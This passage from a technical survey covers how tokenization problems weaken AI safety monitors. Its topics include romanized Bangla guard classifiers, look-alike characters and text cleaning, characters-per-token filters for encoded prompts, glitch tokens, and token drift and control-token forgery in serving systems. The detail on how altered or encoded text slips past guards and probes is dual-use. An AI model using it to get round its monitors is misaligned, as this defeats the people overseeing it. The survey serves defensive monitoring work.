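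However, the test set makes the task easier than it would be in use. The published scores imply about 17 false alarms among the 698 safe native-script prompts and 23 among the romanized ones. The classifier made no mistakes on the 576 templated product requests, so all these errors fall on the other 122 safe prompts, where its false-alarm rate was about 14% in native script and 19% in Latin letters. The classifier may partly have learned to let product complaints pass and to flag everything else.

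The romanized prompts in the training and test sets also came from the same translation model, with no human check. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, and real users will spell many words differently from this model. The results come from a single training run, but they still strongly support including every common written form in the training data, because no single form was enough and adding the others did not reduce accuracy on native script. Developers of a Bangla guard should collect both harmless and harmful romanized messages from real users and measure false alarms separately for each form.

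General instructions help little. When Wang and colleagues warned the models in the prompt that characters might be altered, the models kept a larger share of their correct verdicts, but the average gain was only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Cleaning the text before the monitor reads it

Unicode normalization can undo some alterations, but look-alike letters from different scripts need a separate replacement table. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this kind of cleaning on detectors of AI-written text, which face a similar problem. Its procedure removes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes using a hand-picked table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC normalization.

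Unicode's longer list of confusable characters caught 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but it did not restore detection. It also changed 15% of unaltered documents, versus 3% for the short table. Four of the nine detectors then wrongly flagged more human-written documents, an increase that did not occur with the short table.

Cleaning the text gave similar gains in a test on a safety classifier. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a small Polish classifier and measured it on 520 prompts under six kinds of character alteration. The alterations changed 8.7% of its labels on average, and cleaning the text first reduced this to 3.0%. Cleaning also raised macro-F1 from 0.405 to 0.473, close to the 0.496 for unaltered text, and restored every label for look-alike letters. The team points out that its program reverses alterations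 it had generated itself, so the result is weak evidence about forms that nobody anticipated.

Text should be normalized when the monitor is in use, not when its training data is prepared. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that normalizing the training texts removed variation that the detector could learn from. The final version of the detector trains on raw text and normalizes only in use.

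Replacement tables are risky for multilingual services. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble repairs English words that contain look-alikes, but it damages Russian words by replacing only some of their letters. An operator could limit replacement to words that already mix scripts, but would then miss words written entirely in look-alikes.

Cleaning doesn't help with romanized Bangla, which is already written in ordinary Latin letters. It works better with guard models than with activation probes, because a guard model can classify a cleaned copy while the monitored model answers the original. With a probe, the operator would have to clean the text the monitored model answers, and NFKC can change that text's meaning.

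### Flagging text with few characters per token

Instead of repairing unusual text, a filter can look for its effect on the tokenizer. Text unlike the tokenizer's training data breaks into many short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turn this into a rule:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens.

The filter flags a message when its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The check adds almost no computation because the model has to tokenize its input anyway.

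They tested the rule on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, using four tokenizers. The best thresholds lay between 2.69 and 2.92, and accuracy exceeded 99% for every tokenizer and every encoding. A sliding-window version applies the same rule to short runs of tokens to find encoded passages inside ordinary text.

Even these results would mean many false alarms in a large service. With Qwen3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings, which suggests that the errors were nearly always the same ordinary prompts. If so, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.8%, or 8,000 per million harmless messages, because each comparison had equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts. By comparison, the production monitor of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Using a window of a few tokens would raise further false alarms on numbers and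 codes. For example, BERT splits "9,323.0" into five pieces, an average of only 1.4 characters per token.

The risk is greatest for languages that the tokenizer splits finely. Bengali script with Qwen3's vocabulary has little more than one character per token, so a threshold of 2.69 would flag practically every Bengali message. Zychlinski and Kainan saw the same problem with Chinese and Arabic and added a second check with GPT-2's older tokenizer. It often splits a letter of another script into several tokens, none of which is a valid character. When a program decodes these tokens one by one, each yields at least one placeholder symbol, and the total comes out longer than the original text:

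(sum of the lengths of the separately decoded tokens) / (length of the text) > 1.

The ratio is 1 for Latin-script text, so the operator can use it to recognise messages in other scripts and exempt them from the threshold. The filter then gives those messages no protection, and the threshold still applies to Latin-script languages that the tokenizer splits into many tokens. The romanized prompts of Kabir and colleagues average 6.8 characters per word, including spaces. If a tokenizer needed more than about 2.5 tokens for a word of that length, the filter would flag harmless romanized Bangla as encoded text.

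A low number of characters per token indicates unusual text, which may or may not be harmful. Wang and colleagues warn against blocking text for its appearance, since dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts are all legitimate. It is safer to use the number to decide which messages go to a stronger monitor, with a threshold that the operator has calibrated on harmless messages in each language.

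### Reading bytes or pixels instead of tokens

A more radical remedy is to drop the fixed vocabulary. A byte-based model, unlike one with a byte-level tokenizer, receives individual bytes and learns during training how to group them.

Google's Jigsaw unit used such a model in Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe its design, which builds on *Charformer* (2021). At each position i, the model forms candidate blocks of one to four bytes and gives each block size b a weight pᵦ,ᵢ. The four weights add up to 1. It then combines the blocks' vectors xᵦ,ᵢ:

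xᵢ = p₁,ᵢ x₁,ᵢ + p₂,ᵢ x₂,ᵢ + p₃,ᵢ x₃,ᵢ + p₄,ᵢ x₄,ᵢ.

Finally, it averages neighbouring positions to halve the sequence length. An unusual letter changes the weights and vectors around it, but it can't split a whole word into different vocabulary items.

Lees and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of the letters in English comments. The byte-based model scored higher than three alternatives at every rate, although all of them declined. After further training on comments with 30% of letters altered, it reached an AUROC of 0.860, slightly above the 0.845 for a small version of mT5, Google's multilingual subword model. Training on the altered form again accounted for much of the performance.

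The advantage did not extend to romanized text. On romanized Hindi, the byte-based model with 102 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.954, two mT5 models had 0.962 and 0.967, and a larger byte-based model had 0.968. Another subword model, with a vocabulary made for online comments, scored only 0.832. Scores varied much more among subword models than between byte-based and subword models, consistent with the Bangla results.

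A byte limit also holds less text in some scripts than in others. Lees and colleagues pretrained their model on sequences of at most 512 bytes, which hold about 90 words of English but only about 30 words of Bangla, because each Bengali letter takes three bytes. Speed was not a serious obstacle, since the smaller model had a median response time of 45 milliseconds in a load test at 1,000 requests per second on one of Google's AI chips. The larger version went into service for ten languages in December 2021. Perspective API will close entirely on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which mentions no technical failing and says the developers are turning to "new challenges".

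Pixel-based models read text as an image. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained one on eight languages and compared it with a tokenizer-based model trained on the same corpus. When they replaced 10% of the letters in English reading tasks with similar-looking ones, the pixel-based models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, while the tokenizer-based models kept 26% to 56%. The test favours pixel-based models because the researchers used only substitutes that looked right in the model's own fonts. Accuracy fell sharply on text in an unfamiliar font.

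No one has tested this model on moderation yet, and its ordinary performance is weak. The largest version, with 477 million parameters, correctly predicted the last word of 13.4% of unaltered English passages, compared with 18.8% for the tokenizer-based model, which has 124 million. Reading shapes also can't make up for a language missing from the training data. Neither model was trained on Bengali before Hu and colleagues fine-tuned them to sort Bengali sentences by topic, and both then scored 17.7%.

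## Vocabulary audits and glitch tokens

Glitch tokens can make even canonically split text unfamiliar to a monitor. Because a vocabulary is finite, developers can check every token before deploying a model or monitor.

### How a token stays untrained

Developers usually train the tokenizer before the model, and on less text. Any string that is frequent enough in that text becomes a token. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token occurs in its input. Most models have separate embeddings for input and output, and training adjusts an input embedding only when its token appears. If the string is almost absent from the model's training text, the embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the model learns very little about the token.

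In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some of these strings to their source in StarCoder2, a family of code models with published tokenizer data. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated dummy Latin text to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Others came from one file of word-game solutions in Swiss German dialects. BPE counts every occurrence equally, so one repetitive file can put a string into the vocabulary.

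The risk grows when developers reuse a tokenizer for a model trained on different text. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the username " SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo's test did not confirm this token as under-trained in GPT-2, but did in GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text. In GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same text as its tokenizer, they confirmed 1% of the suspicious tokens they tested. In OLMo, which uses almost the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, they confirmed about 18%.

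Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer forms "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure" and keeps both tokens. The longer token then replaces the shorter one almost everywhere, so the model is rarely trained on the fragment.

### Finding suspects in the embeddings

Land and Bartolo first set aside tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that no text can produce. They detect the second group by decoding each token and encoding the result again. If a different token comes back, the original is unreachable.

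They then rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. In models with separate input embeddings, they use the embedding's length, because many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks unused weights a little at every training step. Other models use the same embeddings for input and output. There, training pushes all tokens that are never the correct next token in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and calculate for each token's embedding eᵢ

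cᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

The value is 0 if the embedding points in the same direction as u and 1 if the two are at right angles, so a low value is suspicious.

Finally, they ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using prompts in which an ordinary token would be almost certain to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all of these prompts.

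Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo because its developers provided counts of how often each token occurs in the training text. The indicators followed these counts across ten orders of magnitude. When they ran the repetition test on the whole vocabulary instead of the top 2%, they found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%. In most of the models they examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

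### Testing what the model can do with a token

Other audits define glitch tokens by the model's behaviour. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, and collected 7,895 such tokens.

Such tests are slow for large vocabularies, so the team built a tool called GlitchHunter, which relies on glitch tokens tending to have similar embeddings. It builds a graph linking each token to its nearest neighbours, groups linked tokens into clusters and tests which clusters contain glitch tokens. It then builds a new graph from those clusters and repeats the process until the graph stops changing. The tool saved 73% of the queries but found only 63% of the glitch tokens, averaged over eight models.

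*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's internal activations instead. It runs the repetition test on a tenth of the vocabulary and trains a small classifier to distinguish glitch tokens from normal ones by their activations. The classifier then screens the remaining tokens, and the repetition test checks each one it flags. This took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token. It found 64% of the glitch tokens, while GlitchHunter found 27% in the same comparison. GlitchProber raised no false alarms, but that follows from the final check and is little evidence of the classifier's accuracy. *GlitchMiner* (2026) describes another shortcut, which uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about its next word.

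All of these shortcuts can miss glitch tokens, so a complete list requires testing the whole vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models, with one prompt each for repeating, spelling and counting. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one test on 22,026 of its 128,256 tokens, or 17.17%. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 29,451 of 248,320, or 11.86%. *GlitchPatch* also cites user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

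### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the difference in counts comes from different definitions. The table's first row is their count, and the others are from Tang and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Criterion | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 2% most suspicious, with a repetition probability below 1% | 556 | 0.4% |
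| Model fails to repeat the token | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Model fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Model fails to repeat, spell or count it | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Even for repetition alone, the two standards differ widely. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and another token 40%, it produces the wrong one and fails Tang and colleagues' test. The same model passes under Land and Bartolo's rule, because 30% is well above the 1% limit. The full-vocabulary test also includes tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

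Spelling and counting tests add failures that may be unrelated to under-training. A model receives a token as one unit, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that the models count correctly for at least 80% of their tokens, which suggests that the failures are specific to certain tokens. But small error rates add up. A model that made independent errors on 3% of well-trained tokens in each of three tests would fail at least one test on 8.7% of those tokens.

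Llama-3.1-70B uses the same tokenizer as the 8B model, and Meta presumably trained it on much the same text. It failed on 15,878 tokens, 28% fewer than the 8B model. Many of the smaller model's failures therefore seem to reflect its limited ability as well as gaps in its training data.

The number of glitch tokens found also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 in the chat version of Llama-2-7B with a repetition test. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, also used a repetition test on that model and found 4,743. They had excluded 229 unsuitable tokens beforehand, which can explain at most 229 of the 1,682-token difference. The rest must come from differences in wording or scoring. For example, the *GlitchCleaner* prompt already contains the beginning of the answer, which makes the task easier. Land and Bartolo confirmed just 20 glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B.

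A developer who wants to know which tokens a model has barely learned should use the strict count. The broad count is better as a list of tokens to test further, because many of them may cause no trouble in a normal sentence.

### How often they turn up in ordinary text

In the GlitchHunter study, Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chats. If they were spread evenly, a 100-token message would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. Most of these occurrences can't involve under-trained tokens, because tokens this common in ordinary text would also be common in training data. One example for Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Llama, is `doesn`, the first part of "doesn't". Vicuna couldn't spell it out with hyphens between the letters, but the token must have appeared many times in its training data.

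Tang and colleagues found far fewer in standard benchmarks. On average across ten models, 1.9% of questions contained a glitch token, ranging from 0.6% of arithmetic problems to 7.6% of programming tasks. Programs contain many run-together names, which may explain the higher figure. The glitch tokens rarely affected the answer, since replacing them with normal tokens in 489 cases changed only seven answers between right and wrong.

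A glitch token matters much more when the task depends on the token itself. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a fort-building game, but when the name had a space in the middle, it correctly described an icon library. The team sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in three tasks, which were answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code. The model failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

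### What happens inside the model

To see how glitch tokens affect a model's processing, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B 6,425 prompts with glitch tokens and the same number with normal tokens. They compared the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the activations in the feed-forward part of each layer. The activations formed a fairly compact cluster for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens, and the attention weights were also distributed differently. The gap was largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32, counting from zero. Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B showed similar differences. Fan and colleagues also found that the gap in Mistral-7B widened with depth, mainly in the feed-forward part.

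These measurements may overstate how much a glitch token disrupts ordinary reading. Every prompt was a request to repeat the token, so the late layers were also computing an answer, and that answer was wrong for every glitch token. Activations also tend to grow with depth, which can increase the measured distance even if the relative difference stays the same.

Glitch tokens seem to have little effect on how models understand the rest of a sentence. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into ordinary sentences and asked three models about the other words. The models answered 87% to 92% of these questions correctly, and replacing the glitch token changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The replacement had a small effect on prediction, reducing the models' average error (measured as log loss) on the next 32 tokens by 3.8%.

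### What this could mean for monitors

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can create safety risks in moderation systems as well as in language models. There seem to be no published measurements of how glitch tokens in ordinary text change the miss rate or false-alarm rate of a guard model or an activation probe, so their effect on everyday monitoring has to be inferred.

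A guard model fine-tuned from an open language model inherits that model's vocabulary, and fine-tuning should do little to improve how it handles tokens that are missing from the safety data. The guard probably inherits many of the model's glitch tokens, though not the exact list. Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B share a tokenizer, but their lists of glitch tokens were only 42% similar in the GlitchHunter study. A guard that misreads one word can still use the rest of the message, so its verdict should change mainly when that word is decisive, such as the name of a drug or a piece of software.

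A guard with a different vocabulary would usually split the same string into ordinary tokens, but it has its own glitch tokens, so operators should audit the guard's vocabulary as well as the model's. A repetition test can't be run on a guard that returns only a label, but its developers can still examine its embeddings.

An activation probe is more directly exposed to glitch tokens, because they alter the activations it takes as input. Zhang and colleagues' classifier could recognise many glitch tokens from activations alone, so the differences are systematic. A safety probe trained on few such activations might score them too high or too low. Too high a score would do the most harm under the maximum rule. The smaller deviations in early layers are another reason to prefer an early-to-middle layer, although the measurements did not involve safety probes.

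The serving software has every token's number, so as a simple precaution, the operator of a probe can have it check each number against a list of confirmed glitch tokens and send any message that contains one to a guard with a different vocabulary. The strict list would suit this purpose better than the broad one, which could trigger a second check for many harmless messages.

Monitors that read only replies should encounter severely under-trained tokens less often. By Land and Bartolo's criterion, the model gives such a token a probability below 1% even when prompted to produce it, so it should almost never generate one unprompted.

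### Repairing the input

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token makes the tokenizer leave the token's parts separate. This often repairs the token, because models tolerate many unusual segmentations. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens this way, or about 8,100. But the change also made the model fail on 9.7% of the normal tokens, or about 10,300, so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

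The damage occurs because longer tokens depend on the same merges. Without the rule for "rastructure", Qwen's tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure" in the usual way and splits it into three tokens. The model then fails the tests on a word it used to handle. Also deleting the rules for the smaller parts harmed a larger number of normal tokens.

GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token in the tokenizer's canonical output with normal tokens that decode to the same bytes. It does not change the merge rules. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because the replacement applies only where "rastructure" is a token in the final sequence.

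A search carried out in advance determines the best replacement for each glitch token. The program looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, ranks them with a quick estimate of how likely they are to fail, and tests up to eight in full prompts. A candidate must pass three check prompts. The program then calculates its utility from twelve other prompts:

U = F/12 − 2 × R/P − 0.02 × A/8,

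where P is the number of prompts on which the model succeeded with the original token, R is the number of those that now fail, F is the number of earlier failures that now succeed, and A is the number of added tokens.

Suppose the model succeeded on six of the twelve prompts with the original token. A three-token replacement corrects five of the six failures but causes one new failure. Then U = 5/12 − 2 × 1/6 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.08, above the required minimum of 0.05. A second new failure would make the utility negative, and the program would reject the candidate. The best candidate must then pass four more prompts to replace the original token.

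Across ten models, this method repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens (range 80.5% to 91.0%). The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token became a glitch token, because the program never replaces normal tokens. However, the prompts used to select replacements tested the same three skills as the final evaluation, so the tasks with named things, copied sentences and code are a better guide to practical benefit. Average accuracy on those tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, though the models still failed almost a third of the time.

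In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens had no usable replacement, and most of these were short pieces and single bytes. The replacement table also works with only one tokenizer and one version of the model, so developers have to rebuild it after fine-tuning. Rebuilding it took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight A100 processors. Once the table exists, the replacements add less than 0.1% to the average response time.

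The repair doesn't affect a guard model that receives plain text, because the text doesn't change. If the guard has its own glitch tokens, it needs its own table. A streaming monitor or activation probe that shares the model's tokens receives the replacement sequence, with up to eight extra tokens for each glitch token. The new activations are probably closer to those in a probe's training data, but the probe also produces more scores, so the operator should recheck the threshold.

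An experimenter could use the same replacements to run the missing test on monitors. They could run a monitor on harmful and harmless messages that contain glitch tokens, once with the original tokens and once with the replacements, and count how many verdicts change at a fixed threshold. Both versions would have to reach the monitor as token numbers, because decoding the repaired prompt to text and encoding it again with the ordinary tokenizer would bring back the glitch tokens.

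## Audits of serving systems that decode and re-encode text

Serving software, which runs a model for its users, often decodes tokens into text and later re-encodes that text. The new tokens can differ from the originals, so a monitor and the model it watches may process different tokens even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. Most measurements of this mismatch come from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model on its own outputs and need the exact tokens it generated.

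A typical chat service goes through these steps:

1. The client, such as an app, sends the conversation as a list of messages.
2. A template joins the messages into one string, with control tokens between them. These are reserved vocabulary items that mark, for example, where a message starts and who wrote it. The tokenizer then encodes the string.
3. The model generates a reply token by token, and the server decodes it.
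4. A parser sorts the text into fields for the answer, the model's reasoning and any tool calls, which are requests to run another program. The server sends these fields to the client.
5. For the next turn, the client sends back the whole list, including the reply and any tool results, and the server starts again at step 2.

Such an interface is stateless: the server doesn't keep the tokens of the reply between turns but reconstructs them from the text.

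### Why encoding doesn't undo decoding

A tokenizer always returns the canonical tokenization of a text, so for a token sequence t,

encode(decode(t)) = t

holds only if t is canonical. *T1* (2026), which describes the training of agents that work in a computer terminal, defines token drift as the failure of this equation.

Models occasionally generate non-canonical sequences because they give every token sequence some probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains. Microsoft Research's Agent Lightning team gives an example in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used open serving program. The model writes "HAVING" as `H|AVING`, and the tokenizer later re-encodes the text as `HAV|ING`.

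*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that with BPE, Unigram or WordPiece, once a token sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow. A single non-canonical split therefore makes the tokens of a long reply differ from those produced by re-encoding its text.

### How often replies change

Dong and Qin (2026) report the most detailed audit in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* They sampled eight answers to each of 256 prompts from four open models, then decoded and re-encoded every answer. The prompts were three-digit additions or school-level word problems, and the word problems were tested with and without a chat template. The table shows the share of answers whose tokens changed.

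| Model | Addition | Word problems | Word problems, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The smallest model produced 193 of the 219 changed answers. Changed answers differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, so no setting had more than 0.08% of its tokens changed. These answers contained 274 stretches of differing tokens. In 201 of them, re-encoding merged tokens that the model had generated separately. In 65 it moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens, and in 8 it split tokens further.

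Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, found much higher rates. They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths, and 33.6% of Llama 2 7B's 200-token texts changed, although the share of changed tokens was only about 0.2%. The two figures are compatible because a text counts as changed if even one of its tokens does. The formula for false alarms under the maximum rule applies here too. If each of n tokens changes independently with probability q, the text changes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which comes close to the measured rates for Llama 2:

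| Tokens in the text | Tokens changed | Texts changed, by the formula | Texts changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.176% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.215% | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| 200 | 0.228% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
| 400 | 0.223% | 59.1% | 53.0% |

The measured values are slightly lower because changed tokens come in groups. When `no|body` becomes "nobody", for instance, two tokens change together.

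Length explains part of the gap between the two studies, since Dong and Qin limited addition problems to 24 tokens and word problems to 200. They also used instruction-tuned models and excluded the least likely tokens from sampling. Yan and Murawaki report that Llama 2 often generated markers for the start or end of a text, which caused lasting mismatches under the tokenizer's default settings. The 33.6% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary chat replies.

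Low rates in English may not carry over to other languages. In German, *Tokenization Multiplicity* found non-canonical sequences in 6% to 22% of outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5% to 29% from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, depending on the task. When one of OpenAI's models split a word non-canonically in a long translation into German, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases. A mismatch can therefore affect every mention of a word that a monitor's verdict depends on.

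### Appended text can change earlier tokens

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, give an example from Llama 3.1's tokenizer. A text ends in " pipe", and the next piece starts with "line". The tokenizer produces two tokens, ` pipe|line`, if it encodes the pieces separately, but the single token ` pipeline` if it encodes them together. Encoding them together therefore removes the last token of the old text and moves every later token one position earlier.

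This happens because most tokenizers first split text into short pieces, roughly words, and then apply their merges within each piece. New text can extend the last piece, which may change the merges inside it.

Re-encoding a fixed number of characters before the join isn't always enough. Zhang and Cao found counterexamples to every such rule they formulated. For example, if a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, appending an 8 to 1234567 changes `1|234|567` to `12|345|678`. In a longer number, tokens further from the join would change too.

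Their system instead re-encodes a short stretch before the new text and looks for a boundary that text on the other side provably can't affect. If it finds none, it tries a longer stretch and eventually the whole text. In replayed agent sessions, the first stretch was enough for 56,049 of 56,052 additions. The other three needed a longer stretch, but not the whole text. A streaming monitor with its own tokenizer could use the same check to keep its earlier tokens without risking an error.

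This problem rarely occurs between messages, because tokenizers don't merge ordinary text with the control tokens that separate them. It arises within a message, for example when a reply arrives in pieces or a tool inserts its result into a sentence. Dong and Qin examined worked solutions in which a calculator's result follows an equals sign. Encoding the whole text at once instead of piece by piece changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, the equals sign had merged with a decimal point or a minus sign.

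### Rewritten messages and control tokens

Parsers and templates can also change the text itself. *No Token Left Behind* (2026), by LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, describes two common cases. In the first, a model may write a tool call without spaces after commas and colons. The server stores the call as structured data, and the template later writes it out with spaces. In the second, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the latest user message.

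Dong and Qin constructed some test cases of this kind. The text changed in all nine rewritten tool calls and in four of the six conversations to which they reapplied a template. Since they chose the cases themselves, these figures don't show how often such changes occur in practice.

When a server decodes and re-encodes a model's output, a control token can return as ordinary text. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, run as a coding agent. At a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, the model sometimes generated a control token in the wrong place. The parser treated the control token's written form as part of a tool's name, and the call failed because no such tool existed. On the next turn, the server encoded the faulty name as ordinary text, so the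 single control token became several ordinary tokens.

The team noticed the problem when the server's cache, which reuses earlier computation only if the tokens match, suddenly stopped finding matches. The model solved 42% of the tasks in a coding benchmark before the repair and 64.64% after it. The repair discards a malformed reply and samples another, so the gain comes mainly from replacing broken tool calls, not from preventing re-encoding itself.

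Re-encoding can also turn ordinary text into a control token. Dong and Qin found three Llama outputs in which the model had spelled out the written form of a control token in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding produced the real one. The same could happen when a user pastes a chat log or a template's documentation into a message.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 popular chat tokenizers and found that all of them could convert text in a user's message into control tokens. The setting that developers usually recommend to prevent this did not fully work in more than half of them. In the paper's remedy, the template layer writes control tokens directly as numbers, and a second encoder handles message content. This encoder has the same vocabulary but no written form for any control token, so no message can produce one.

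On ordinary prompts, the remedy produced the same token sequences as standard encoding for all five models tested. With the remedy, the models correctly answered 59.9% of questions about text containing their own control strings, compared with 8.5% under standard encoding and at most 24.1% with filters that deleted or replaced the strings. The remedy stops only some deliberate forgeries, because models can also respond to text that merely resembles a control token.

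A guard model needs the same protection because it also receives the message inside a template with its own control tokens, and a string pasted into the message could be mistaken for one.

### Consequences for guard models and streaming monitors

A guard model encodes the text afresh, so rewriting is a greater risk than unusual token splits. A guard that receives only the answer field misses the reasoning and the tool calls, and one that reads the client's message list may get an altered tool call. It is safer to give the guard the decoded output before the parser changes it, with control tokens left visible as text.

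The streaming monitor in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* can take the model's tokens directly if the two share a vocabulary, but for other models it has to work from text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) attaches training labels to stretches of text from the start of a reply, so developers can reuse the labels for a monitor with a different tokenizer. In use, though, that monitor has to encode replies that may end mid-word.

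A reply can also end in the middle of a character, since byte-level tokenizers split some characters between tokens. If a server decodes each token separately, it replaces the incomplete bytes with placeholder symbols, and joining the pieces doesn't restore the character. Firestone and colleagues trace bugs in four serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, to this error. A monitor reading this stream would receive damaged text, mostly in languages whose characters take several bytes. The server can prevent this by holding back incomplete bytes until the next token completes the character.

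Waiting also removes many temporary mismatches. Yan and Murawaki checked whether mismatches that appeared when the model generated a token persisted to the end of the text. They disappeared in 88% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote in Chinese, and in 9% for Llama 2, which wrote in English. This is consistent with the proof that a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical, because the proof assumes that decoding loses no information. Qwen often generated tokens containing only part of a character, which decode to placeholders until the rest arrives.

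*SentGuard* avoids splitting words or characters by waiting for the end of each sentence before checking it. The user sees only sentences that have passed the check, and the model generates the next sentence in the meantime.

### Consequences for activation probes

A probe that runs during generation has the model's own tokens, but developers who train or test it on saved transcripts have to encode the text and run it through the model again. Suppose the model wrote the first of these sequences, and re-encoding produced the second:

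`There| is| no|body| in| the| kitchen|.`

`There| is| nobody| in| the| kitchen|.`

The live probe's seventh score is for "kitchen", but the seventh token after re-encoding is the full stop. A program that matched scores to text by token number would highlight the wrong text from there on. Of the 274 differing stretches that Dong and Qin found, 209 changed the number of tokens and would cause this kind of shift.

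*MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, shows the effect in real records. The researchers reconstructed token counts from the saved text of 193 unfinished replies, each with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The count was exactly 4,096 for 178 replies, one too low for three, one too high for another three, and five too high for one. Storing each token's character positions with its score prevents such errors, as it does for labelled spans.

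Re-encoding also changes the context of every token after the first difference. If a third of the texts are affected, as with Llama 2 at 200 tokens, and the changes are spread evenly, about 18% of all tokens come after a change, though only 0.2% are themselves different. The hidden states of most of these later tokens probably differ little, since the effect of a typo in the experiment by David and colleagues had largely faded within ten tokens. Removed reasoning is more serious, because the replay then lacks whole passages that the model had in its context.

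The audits didn't run any safety monitors, so the number of verdicts that change is unknown. Developers who have saved the original tokens can measure it by running a probe on both the original and the re-encoded sequence and comparing the verdicts at a fixed threshold. They should first separate cases where the text changed from cases where only the tokens changed. LMSYS does this with a program that checks whether the control tokens match and then compares the decoded text that lies between those tokens.

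### Passing the original tokens to the monitor

*Agentic RL* (2026), an article published by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reduces the solution to one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The software keeps the generated tokens in a growing list, decodes them only to find tool calls, and encodes only new text. This requires a template that leaves earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result follows. Of 19 model families tested, 18 had such a template, and the exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line correction.

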